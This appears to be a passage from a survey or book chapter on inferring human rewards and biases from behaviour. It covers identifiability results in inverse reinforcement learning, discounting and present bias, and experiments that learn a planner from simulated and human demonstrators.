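People from other times are a better source of variety. The heroes of the *Iliad* prize skill at violence above almost everything, and some medieval Christians thought it virtuous to cause themselves pain. Exceptions like these show that a value is not universal, so an observer should be less confident about assigning it to the planner. They are not decisive, though, because the account in which everyone's planner shies away from pain can still explain a monk who whips himself by giving him an equally strong liking for pain.

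### Drawing the line by convention

Perhaps we should decide which constant things count as values. Testers do something like this when they set the average ability of one group to zero. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* notes that people often agree in their judgements of each other's irrationality. Almost everyone would say that avoiding injury is a value, and that paying more for chocolate because of the digits in one's social security number is not. The observer could write down judgements like these and use them to sort whatever turns out to be constant.

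This may be the most practical of the replies, and it works for injury. But invariance now only identifies what people have in common, and the list of judgements determines which of those things are values and which are biases. The convention is also not arbitrary in the way that the zero point of an ability scale is, since that can be moved without changing anything people care about. Moving injury from the value list to the bias list would put Ben on the frozen pitch.

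In harder cases, people have no clear judgement or their judgements conflict. People presumably evolved to like sugar and fat because these were good sources of energy when food was scarce. Now that food is plentiful, many people regard the craving as a flaw in their decision-making. People also evolved to enjoy sex because it led to children, but most don't think a couple using contraception is making a mistake, although the Catholic Church objects to it. Both would be errors if choices had to serve their original purpose, but neither would be if they only had to be enjoyable. Anyone who drew up the list would have to settle many such cases, and different people would settle them differently.

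A helper can act sensibly without settling whether every shared dislike is a value or a bias. Suppose it gives a probability of p that Ben's dislike of injury is a value. The frozen match is then worth 3 − 5p on average, and the helper will choose the concert whenever p is more than 0.4. If the possible harm to Ben were 100 instead of 5, it would choose the concert whenever p is more than 0.02. A little doubt is therefore enough to prevent the worst mistakes of this kind. The drawback is that the helper will also leave some real biases alone. Suppose everyone avoids injections as though each did 5 worth of harm, and an injection would do Ben 4 worth of good. The helper will recommend it only if the probability that the dislike is a value is below 0.8.

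### How much could the planner absorb?

The damage depends on how much of what people want is common to everyone. In the football example, the observer lost one value and kept two. But suppose sleep, food, safety, health and company each contribute 10 to anyone's week, while hobbies contribute 3. If the planner absorbs everything people share, the helper sees only 3 out of 53, or about 6% of what makes Ben's week good.

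The loss can be larger than that suggests, because a helper will sacrifice anything it believes has no value. If an extra training session at three in the morning would add 0.1 to Ben's enjoyment of football, the helper would book it, because it believes lost sleep doesn't matter to him. If he protested, the helper would have the same excuse as before.

Some people think that nearly all human values are shared at a deep enough level, and that most apparent differences come from beliefs, habits and circumstances. Others point to how much moral attitudes have changed over the centuries. If the first group is right, the method will miss most of what matters. It would do worst if everyone had the same tastes, as Stigler and Becker describe. The reward would then be the same for everyone, so the planner could absorb all of it. This would leave a reward of zero and a planner that produces everyone's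 behaviour without any reward, which is the indifferent planner that watching many people was supposed to exclude.

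## What is proved about learning from many people and many tasks

Most theorems about learning from several people assume that everyone has the same reward, while the planner or the world varies. This is nearly the reverse of the method, which would fail if everyone wanted the same things, because the whole reward could then be counted as part of the planner. The theorems are still useful because they show how much an observer can learn from variation and what the observer has to assume first. In some of them the observer knows the planner completely, and in others part of it is unknown.

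### When the observer knows the planner

An observer who knows exactly how someone plans may still be unable to recover the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what remains ambiguous about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind, and examines which of these ambiguities matter for a given purpose, such as finding the best policy.

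Perfect behaviour is less informative than noisy behaviour. If Ana always takes the doughnut, an observer who knows she is optimal learns only that she prefers it. If she takes it 88% of the time, an observer who knows she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 also learns that the reward gap is 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and for moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

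Both exceptions are harmless while the world stays the same, but the second can matter a great deal if it changes. Suppose Ana's bus is late half the time, and catching it is worth 0 to her on average. A punctual bus might be worth 1 to her and a late one −1. Or she might like having time to read at the stop, so that a punctual bus is worth −5 and a late one 5. She behaves the same way in both cases. If the company then made every bus punctual, a helper would need to know which values were hers. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever actions have different consequences in the new world, the old behaviour may put no limit on the average reward of those actions.

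An obvious remedy is to watch people in more than one world. To see what this can add, it helps to count what is missing in one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, did this for the planner that gets a bonus for varying its actions, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational one. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers missing, one for each state. They are the long-run values v(s), and with the randomness set as at β = 1 the reward is

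r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor and E averages over the states s′ that might follow. Whatever values the observer chooses for v, the formula gives a reward that fits the policy perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

Observing two people who share a reward can supply the missing numbers if the people have different discount factors or are in different environments. A change to the reward that leaves Ana's behaviour the same may alter Ben's. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of cases *value-distinguishing* if the only change that affects neither person's behaviour is adding a constant to every reward. They proved that the reward is then identifiable up to that constant, which is harmless.

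The condition is hard to check in its original form. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to computing the rank of a matrix built from the two discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning it has that many linearly independent columns. The matrix does not depend on behaviour, so an observer can compute its rank before watching anyone. If the two people face the same transition probabilities and differ only in their discount factors, the condition requires that different actions lead to sufficiently different states.

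### Two people and two rooms

Suppose Ana and Ben want the same things, and each is in either a kitchen or a garden. At every step, they either stay or cross to the other place. The observer knows that Ana's discount factor is 0.5 and that Ben's is 0, so Ben considers only the present step. Ben stays 73% of the time in both places. Ana stays 50% of the time in the kitchen and 88% of the time in the garden.

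The observer can infer from Ben's choices that staying is worth 1 more than crossing in either room. But they give no information about which room he likes, because he never thinks about where he will be next.

Ana must find crossing just as unpleasant, since she has the same reward. She nevertheless leaves the kitchen half the time, so the prospect of being in the garden must make up for the loss of 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the garden's long-run value must be 2 higher than the kitchen's. The same difference predicts that she will stay in the garden 88% of the time, which she does. From the formula, staying in the garden is worth more than staying in the kitchen by

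(log 0.88 − log 0.50) + (1 − 0.5) × 2 ≈ 1.57

The observer needed both people. Without Ben, the observer could have assumed that the two rooms had equal long-run values. Ana's choices would then mean that she lost nothing by leaving the kitchen but lost 2 by leaving the garden.

Real data would give only estimates of these percentages. Cao and colleagues warn that when a pair of cases barely meets the condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

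Sometimes an observer cannot learn everything people value, however many people it watches and even if it knows how all of them plan. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any world in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what people do and of the rest of the state. Suppose Ana and Ben both gain 5 from every sunny day. They get the 5 whatever they do, so it never affects their choices and the observer cannot discover that they like the sun. A helper considering whether they should move to a sunnier town would need to know this. The football example is different because the shared value there did affect behaviour, but could be mistaken for part of the planner.

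A helper may also not need to recover the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two people leads to the best policy in a third world. In games, one fixed pair of policies may not determine a player's exact reward, so *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly looks for a reward that would lead the player to respond to others in nearly the same way.

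### When nobody knows the discount factors

The calculation for the two rooms depended on knowing that Ana was the one who looked ahead. Suppose the observer swaps the two discount factors, believing that Ana's is 0 and Ben's is 0.5. A single reward, up to a constant, still fits everything they both do.

| | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in garden | Leave garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana looks ahead | 0 | −1 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
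| Ben looks ahead | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

A helper who found them in the kitchen would send them to the garden under the first account and keep them in the kitchen under the second. Any two different discount factors fit these percentages with some reward.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where people share a reward but each has an unknown discount factor. They tried discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In their simplest simulated world, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted the behaviour of two people, and about 40% of the resulting rewards worked poorly in new tasks. With three people, only the true discount factors fitted, in that world and in two others.

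This result is encouraging, but it was found in three simulated worlds and has not been proved for all worlds. Yao and colleagues argue that each extra person usually adds more equations than unknowns. In the two rooms, however, every new person after Ben would add only one independent equation and one unknown discount factor, so the observer could watch a thousand people there without finding the reward.

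Their simulated people also discount exponentially, so each step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the main earlier work on identifiability, including Cao and colleagues' work, makes the same assumption. No single discount factor can describe the hyperbolic discounting discussed earlier.

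### When mistakes have a known limit

An observer could assume only that people's mistakes don't lose them too much reward, without choosing a formula for those mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who watches one person known to be optimal and others who may not be. For each of the others, the observer knows an upper limit on how much reward their policy loses compared with the optimal one.

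Suppose two racing drivers approach a bend, and the inside and outside lines each have a reward between 0 and 1. The champion takes the inside line, so it must be at least as good as the outside one. That excludes half of all possible pairs of rewards. An amateur takes the outside line, and the observer knows that this loses at most 0.1. The two rewards must therefore be within 0.1 of each other, which leaves only 9.5% of the possible pairs. The amateur's choice is informative because it differs from the champion's and is known to be almost as good. If he had copied the champion, or if the limit had been 1, the observer would have learned nothing from him.

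Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require any demonstrator to be optimal. The observer declares a limit on how far each person falls short of optimal and keeps every reward under which everyone stays within their limit. Each new person can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. If the declared limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward.

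Two guarantees have been proved about the rewards that remain. The first is that if some mixture of the observed people behaves almost optimally, and their limits are small, the optimal policy is nearly the best one under every remaining reward. The second holds even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, someone would exceed their limit if that reward were the true one. This condition requires limits with little slack. For example, if a driver actually loses 0.3, a declared limit of 0.3 may exclude many wrong rewards, while a limit of 0.6 may exclude none.

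A limit on losses can rule out the minimiser, which assuming a shared planner cannot do by itself. At the kiosk, choosing the wrong snack loses 2, so a limit of 1 implies that Ana wants the doughnut she takes. But to set the limit, the observer has to estimate how far people fall short of what they want, which requires some idea of what they want. With racing drivers, lap times give a fair estimate because we already know that they want to go fast. It is much harder to estimate how far people fall short in how they spend their evenings.

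No limit on how far people fall short of optimal behavior can rule out a reward that is the same for every action, because every action is then optimal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding more people does not rule out such rewards either, and they propose separate remedies. Their guarantees do not help here, because every policy is optimal for a person who is indifferent to everything.

A helper can still act when several rewards remain possible. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option whose worst loss under any of them is smallest. The size of that loss also indicates whether more data are needed. In the racing example, a nervous pupil whose coach recommended the outside line would lose at most 0.1. At the kiosk, without any limit on Ana's mistakes, the same rule again results in tossing a coin.

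### When people want different things

A theorem from economics is closer to the method because it does not require people to share a reward. It concerns *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person chooses repeatedly among a few options and each choice affects what happens later. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor in these models, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar developed the result in 2002. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves a version for people who also give extra weight to the present.

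The proof resembles the earlier trade between depth and reward, but it works backwards from the last period, when there is no future to consider. Once the observer sets the reward of one reference option to zero, the choice frequencies give that period's rewards directly. For each earlier period, the observer subtracts the discounted value of the future and treats the remainder as the reward. This works with any discount factor.

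The theorem applies to each person separately. A million people who live in the same world, share a discount factor and want different things would therefore not be enough to determine even that discount factor, which is just one number in their shared planner.

The usual remedy is the exclusion restriction described earlier, which requires something that changes the future but not the present reward. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives an example from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Patients on one drug plan paid 25% of their costs until the year's total reached $2,510, then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. The assumption is that a prescription is worth the same to a patient whether the total so far is $1,000 or $2,400. A patient who thinks ahead may cut back when close to the threshold late in the year, while a short-sighted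 one will wait until the price rises.

Several discount factors may be consistent with the strength of this response. In one numerical example in the same paper, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices. The response depends on how much a person cares about the future and how much is at stake in it, and the discount factor affects both. Someone who cares little about the future can therefore respond as strongly as someone who cares a lot, if more is at stake. The paper proves that one restriction normally leaves a finite number of discount factors, provided we ignore values very close to 1. In some problems it leaves only one, for instance when a later action, such as replacing an engine, wipes out the effects of the earlier choice.

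Researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar for the stronger claim that such a restriction always gives a single answer, but their theorem gets a single answer by restricting a combination of present and future rewards. That combination is hard to interpret, and few natural experiments hold it fixed. Published estimates usually rely on other assumptions as well. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* notes that many assume a particular formula for the reward, so it is unclear how much of the answer comes from the restriction.

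A shared planner does help here. Suppose Ana's choices fit a discount factor of 0.34 or 0.95, while Ben's, in a different situation, fit 0.34 or 0.70. If they have the same discount factor, it must be 0.34. The observer still needed an exclusion restriction for each person, which is an assumption about what that person wants.

### Two unknown numbers instead of one

People's impatience often takes more than one number to describe. A common model multiplies the value of each future reward by a present-bias factor b, and by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. A reward tomorrow is worth bγ of the same reward today, and one the day after is worth bγ². With b = 1 there is no present bias.

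Abbring and colleagues show that if people correctly foresee their own future present bias, two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of pairs (b, γ). In practice, the data give a good estimate of the product bγ but poor estimates of the two factors. For example, b = 0.70 with γ = 0.95 and b = 0.80 with γ = 0.83 both make tomorrow's reward worth about 0.66 of today's. A helper who regarded present bias as a mistake would correct the person with b = 0.70 more than the person with b = 0.80. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour more specific to present bias, such as people paying to restrict their own future choices.

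*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) proves that the timing of task completion alone gives no information about a person's present bias, so procrastination by itself is not evidence of it. In the paper's model, a person has to finish a task by a deadline, and the cost or benefit of doing it varies randomly from day to day. Whatever the person's present bias, the chance that they finish on a given day, if they haven't already, never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any pattern of this kind fits any b and γ, given a suitable distribution of costs and benefits. The proof covers people who foresee their present bias perfectly and people who do not foresee it at all.

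A two-day example shows why. Ana must file her taxes today or tomorrow. Filing costs her 2 on half the days, when she is free, and 10 on the other half. Tomorrow's expected cost is 6, so with no present bias or other discounting, she files today if today's cost is below 6. With b = 0.7, tomorrow's cost feels like 4.2, so she files today if today's cost is below 4.2. Either way, she files on the first day only if the cost is 2, which happens half the time.

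Researchers can estimate b by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, but the estimate then depends on the shape they assume. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias (b = 1) whose costs followed a uniform distribution. An analyst who knew the correct mean, variance and long-run discount factor, but assumed one of four other common shapes, would estimate b to be between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of these wrong models fitted so closely that an analyst with ordinary data would have trouble noticing the mistake.

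More detailed data can help. The analyst could ask the person each day how much they would pay for someone else to finish the task immediately. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five days of answers hardly narrowed the range of b, while twenty days narrowed it a great deal, provided the analyst knew that γ was 1.

### What has to stay constant

Variation helps in these theorems because the observer has already restricted the planner, either by assuming a formula with one or two unknown numbers or by limiting how much people lose. If the planner were unrestricted, the observer could always make a wrong planner fit people's behaviour by relabelling the rewards, for example by reversing every sign. In the two rooms, only the assumed formula rules this out.

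The positive results also hold only if something about people's wants stays constant. Cao, Rolland, Yao and their colleagues assume everyone has the same reward, while the Medicare argument depends on a prescription being worth the same at two levels of spending. None of these results recovers a shared planner when people's rewards can differ without restriction. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both planning horizons and rewards vary.

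A smaller family of planners makes the reward easier to identify, but real people are less likely to belong to it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Some wrong families will not fit the data, so the observer can discard them. But the observer who swapped Ana's and Ben's discount factors would have found a perfect fit and a single reward, and would have kept both Ana and Ben in the kitchen.

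## Learning the planner from simulated demonstrators

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a planner from behaviour. They wrote simulated agents, called *demonstrators*, with known rewards and biases, and checked whether the program could work out the rewards by watching them. Each demonstrator used one planner in thousands of mazes, with different rewards in each maze, so the program was in the same position as an observer of thousands of people who share a planner and want different things.

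### What the program could assume

Assumption 1 in the paper is that the planner is fixed, as discussed earlier, so one neural network represents it in all the mazes. This assumption cannot rule out a planner that minimises reward, paired with rewards that are all reversed, so Shah and colleagues added one of two others. They assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal (Assumption 2a) or that the program knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the mazes (Assumption 2b).

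Like near-optimality, a known reward can exclude the minimiser at the kiosk. Suppose the observer knows that Ana wanted an apple yesterday and saw her take one. Today she takes a doughnut. Of the four possible planners, only the maximiser fits both days, so today she must want the doughnut.

### A neural network that can plan

The program needed a planner that it could adjust gradually to fit the data. Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a design that Tamar, Wu and colleagues had introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). It imitates value iteration, a standard method of finding the best policy. The method gives every square a value of zero and then updates all the values again and again:

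new V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ E[old V(s′)]]

As before, γ is the discount factor and E averages over the squares s′ that might follow. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 10 for every step spent on its last square, and γ is 0.9. After one update, the last square is worth 10 and the others are worth 0. After two, the last square is worth 19 and its neighbour 9. After three, the values are 27.1, 17.1 and, two squares from the end, 8.1. Positive values spread one square further from the reward with each update, and an agent on any square with a positive value can reach the reward by always moving to the more valuable neighbour.

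Image-processing networks contain layers that do almost the same calculation. A *convolution* replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights everywhere. Suppose a move north succeeds 80% of the time, slips west 10% of the time and slips east 10% of the time. The expected future value of moving north is then 0.72 times the value of the northern square plus 0.09 times the value of each of the western and eastern squares. A convolution can calculate this for every square in the maze at once, with one set of weights for each action. The next layer keeps the highest total for each square, which completes one update.

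The network can learn a biased planner because its weights can change. An agent that wrongly believed its moves always succeeded would have weights of 0.9, 0 and 0 in this example. Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the policy, so a program can calculate which changes would bring the policy closer to the observed one, make them, and repeat. This procedure, called gradient descent, works for the rewards as well as the weights.

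The network is only an approximate planner. Tamar and colleagues used more updates for larger mazes, so that the goal could affect every square. Shah and colleagues used ten updates in mazes where a reward could be more than twenty steps away. Shah later told Filan that he thought ten was too few to represent optimal planning exactly. He also recalled that the network learned poorly until he added another layer, which he did after working out by hand which weights would make it optimal and finding that his design could not represent them.

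### Two ways to learn the planner

The method with known rewards, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has three steps:

1. Take 7,000 mazes where the program knows both the reward and the policy. Adjust the network's weights until it turns each reward into something close to the observed policy.
2. Freeze the weights, which now contain the demonstrator's biases.
3. In each of 1,000 other mazes, adjust a guess at the reward until the frozen network turns it into the observed policy.

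The method with an optimal start, Algorithm 2, uses no known rewards from the demonstrator:

1. Generate 7,000 mazes and rewards at random, calculate the optimal policies, and train the network to imitate them.
2. Use this network to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies.
3. Adjust the weights and the rewards together until they reproduce the observed policies as closely as possible.

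The second method uses Assumption 2a only to set the planner's starting point. The last step does not require the planner to stay near-optimal, and how far it drifts depends on the length of training and the size of each adjustment. Filan asked why Shah had not penalised the network for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah answered that starting from an optimal planner was the first approach he thought of and that it seemed to work, but he agreed that a penalty might be easier to control.

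### Twelve demonstrators

In the 14 × 14 mazes described earlier, some of the seven rewards could be penalties, and a move sometimes sent the demonstrator sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, and five had a bias:

- The naive discounter valued the near future too highly and did not foresee its own temptation, so it could set out for a large reward and stop at a small one.
- The sophisticated discounter had the same impatience but foresaw it, and would take a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing the small reward.
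- The myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead and could miss the best reward altogether.
- The overconfident agent underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to penalties.
- The underconfident agent overestimated that chance and made long detours.

Each of the six demonstrators also had a noisy version, which chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities instead of always choosing the one it rated highest. Shah and colleagues ran each test ten times. They scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal policy for it and measuring the true reward that policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

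For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, froze it, and used it to infer rewards whatever the demonstrator's real bias was. Because the network was the same throughout, any difference in score came from learning the planner instead of assuming it. In the table, the columns for noisy and noise-free demonstrators show averages of the paper's scores for individual demonstrators. The last row comes from a planner that calculated its policies without a network.

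| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, no optimal start or known rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

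The 2.6% score for the optimal demonstrator is the most relevant result for the method of invariance, because the program that earned it assumed only that the planner was the same in every maze. The program scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred led to much the same behaviour whichever demonstrator it had watched. A version that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn, instead of together, did slightly worse, at −3.9%, but scored 85.0% when it started from an optimal planner.

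Both successful methods did better on average than either fixed assumption, but almost none of their advantage over assuming optimality came from correcting systematic biases alone. For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner and assuming optimality both scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues suggest that the biases did little harm in these mazes because a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, even if it takes a strange route. The helper can then go there directly and stay.

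Noise reduced the reward earned much more when the demonstrator was assumed to be optimal. For the noisy overconfident agent, assuming optimality earned 7.0% of the possible reward, while learning the planner earned 79.2% with known rewards and 86.3% when learning started from an optimal planner.

Knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected. It made a large difference only for the noisy discounters, where the method given some of the rewards scored 98.5% and 98.8%, against 75.8% and 77.0% for the method with an optimal start. On the other ten demonstrators, the method with an optimal start scored slightly higher on average, at 88.4% against 87.7%. Shah and colleagues think this is because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, and only the method with an optimal start made use of that.

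### Did the network cost more than learning gained?

According to the paper's abstract, the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network in place of an exact planner. The evidence is a test on the optimal demonstrator, in which an exact planner scored 98.1%. The text gives 86.9% for the method with known rewards and 86.2% for the method with an optimal start.

One of these figures is probably a mistake. In the paper's full results, 86.2% is the score for the version that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The method as the paper defines it adjusts them together, and scored 88.5%. The network therefore lowered the score by about 10 or 11 percentage points on this demonstrator. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, learning the planner gained between 7 and 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality and between 19 and 23 over assuming optimality,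 so "dwarfed" is too strong a word for the comparison.

The results support the claim better for the six demonstrators without noise. On these, learning gained essentially nothing over assuming optimality, and the exact planner scored about 9 points higher than both learning methods, even though it treated five biased demonstrators as optimal. Its score fell noticeably only for the myopic agent, to 87.5%, and the learned planners scored lower on that agent, at 81.0% and 82.6%.

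The exact planner averaged only 48.1% on the noisy demonstrators, but this is little evidence about networks. A network trained to imitate optimal agents did equally badly, so the cause is probably the assumption that the demonstrator always chooses the best action. A fair comparison would use an exact planner that expected Boltzmann noise, but the paper's results do not include one. Shah told Filan that someone content to assume Boltzmann rationality could do without the network and would get better results. On the unbiased noisy demonstrator, though, the network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents already scored 90.7%, so an exact version could have gained at most 9.3 points.

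### What the simulations left out

The experimenters programmed the planner to be the same in every maze. The experiment therefore shows what an observer can learn if Assumption 1 is true, but gives no evidence about whether it is true of people. All 8,000 policies from one demonstrator also had the same bias at the same strength, whereas real people differ greatly in biases such as impatience.

Shah and colleagues doubt that a planner stays the same across tasks, but they could not test this with the mazes, which were all versions of one task. The simulated agents had accurate maps. The overconfident and underconfident ones misjudged the chance of slipping in the same way everywhere, so the network could store the error as part of the planner. People have mistaken beliefs about particular things, such as whether a certain café is open, and the network had no way to represent those.

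The program received the demonstrator's full policy, including what the demonstrator would do in squares it might never visit. This is more information than an observer of people would have. According to the paper, the methods are easy to adapt to records of actual routes, but the experiments did not test this.

The experiments also did not test what happens to shared values, because the rewards had no common part. Known rewards should help keep shared values out of the planner. If the 7,000 known rewards had included a dislike of injury that every agent shared, training would not have pushed the network to build that dislike into the planner. Starting from an optimal planner gives weaker protection, because later training can move a shared dislike into the planner whenever that fits the data equally well.

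By late 2020, Shah had doubts about the purpose of the work. He told Filan that he had begun by thinking that a superintelligent system would maximise some function, so the main task was to give it the right one. He no longer agreed with this, and was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He expected a useful assistant to ask questions, read, and check its plans with people, and to spend much less than a fifth of its effort watching them perform the task. He would not bet on the paper mattering for the safety of very capable AI.

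He had also become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. He thought a model of people mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which the Boltzmann model does. He still thought it would probably lead to the wrong reward when people's mistakes are systematic.

### Inferring the reward without a planner

If learning a planner introduces so much error, an observer with known rewards could skip that step. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn behaviour directly into a reward, as other networks learn to turn photographs into labels. They reran the maze experiment with 5,000 known rewards for training and 2,000 for checking progress. For every type of demonstrator, their network scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the older method with known rewards.

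This result suggests that the biased agents' policies contained nearly all the information needed to infer their rewards, and that the older method lost some of it. Schwarzer and colleagues think this happened because the older method had to approximate the planner first and then work backwards through the approximation.

In another experiment, the demonstrated behaviour was much stranger. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal, but in the demonstrations it circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace, as if in a mirror. On a scale where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the goal, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, and one trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Three standard methods that imitate demonstrations all scored below zero, so their robots ended up further from the goal, on average, than they started.

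A fixed planner alone cannot exclude a relabelling like the mirrored goals, but here the known rewards were enough to undo it, without any assumption of near-optimality. The program needed many examples. Its score fell to 0.50 when it had 80 training tasks instead of 1,280, and 100 known reward values per task instead of 10,000.

This method has no explicit planner, but it still depends on one staying constant. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions and with enough data, the inferred reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. Suppose half the customers in the training data were maximisers and half were minimisers, and each group was equally likely to want a doughnut or an apple. A customer who took a doughnut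 would be equally likely to have either reward, so the average would be zero for both snacks.

### Planners with a few unknown settings

Other researchers have written most of the planner themselves instead of learning it from scratch. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that all the agents use the same search procedure and have the same reward, but that some stop searching sooner than others. Its method infers the reward and each agent's *budget*, which is how much the agent searches before acting.

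Suppose someone prefers the orange exit of a maze to the blue one and takes it when the route is easy to find. In another maze, the orange exit is just as close, but the route takes more thought to find, and the person goes to the blue exit instead. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the change, because it makes the chance of an action depend on the action's value and not on how hard that value is to work out. A model with a limited planning budget explains both choices with the same reward.

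Jacob and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their program recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so here the program learned the unknown part of the planner, the budget, better than the agents' rewards. The test conditions were ideal, because the same model that the program fitted had generated the agents.

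*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) allows much more freedom in the goal but fixes the general form of the planner. It represents the demonstrator's goal as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and their order. It evaluates each candidate program by running a hand-built planner that allows for limited rationality in both the choice of steps and the detailed movements.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the reward is known. Before setting off, their simulated drivers form a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some objects, then plan perfectly using that picture. A driver's bias is a set of weights that make the driver more or less likely to notice ice, traffic cones or parked cars. From 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers, the program estimated the weights for ice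 and cones well but did worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that most drivers noticed parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their driving.

In a more realistic simulator, the program also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The surrounding traffic followed real recordings from Waymo, a driverless-car company. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring the biases and the rewards together to future work.

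They also checked whether an unusual reward could explain a biased driver equally well. The driver tended to overlook ice and often crossed two icy patches between cones, each about equally often. An observer who assumed full attention could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's discount factor and randomness. The best-fitting driver moved more erratically, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly avoided one of the two patches. So behaviour can be evidence against a wrong planner when the rewards are restricted, as they were here to one simple bonus. With a separate reward for every action in every position, the observer could have matched how often the driver took each action, and would have concluded that the driver liked ice.

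## Learning the planner from people whose goals are known

Games and paid experiments come close to giving an observer the anchor that test designers rely on. A chess player wants to win, and a volunteer who earns money for good choices presumably wants the money. The rules or payments set the goal, so the observer knows the reward in advance and can attribute departures from the best play to the planner. This rules out the minimiser, as it did at the kiosk. Shah and colleagues gave their program known rewards in some of its mazes, and other researchers have done something similar with real people.

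### Twelve people and a spacecraft

People often fail at a task because they misunderstand how a machine will respond. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied this with Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve volunteers each played 45 games without help, five for each of nine landing sites. The researchers assumed that, apart from random slips, players chose well given what they believed about the game's physics. They searched for the beliefs that best explained the players' actions.

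The game's physics depends on seven numbers, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 random combinations and found that game speed mattered much more than the other six. The speed that best explained people's play was lower than the real speed. Players acted as if they had more time than they did, and they often crashed.

A program then used the slower physics to help the players. Whenever a player chose an action, the program calculated where the player would expect that action to take the spacecraft, then took whichever action came closest to that result in the real game. It did not need a description of the player's goal. With its help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

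The method needs more than one landing site. With a single site, the program could explain every action by supposing that players expected that action to take them straight to the flags. This resembles a degenerate pair, except that the absurd part is a belief instead of a reward. With nine sites, the same set of beliefs has to explain attempts to reach all nine.

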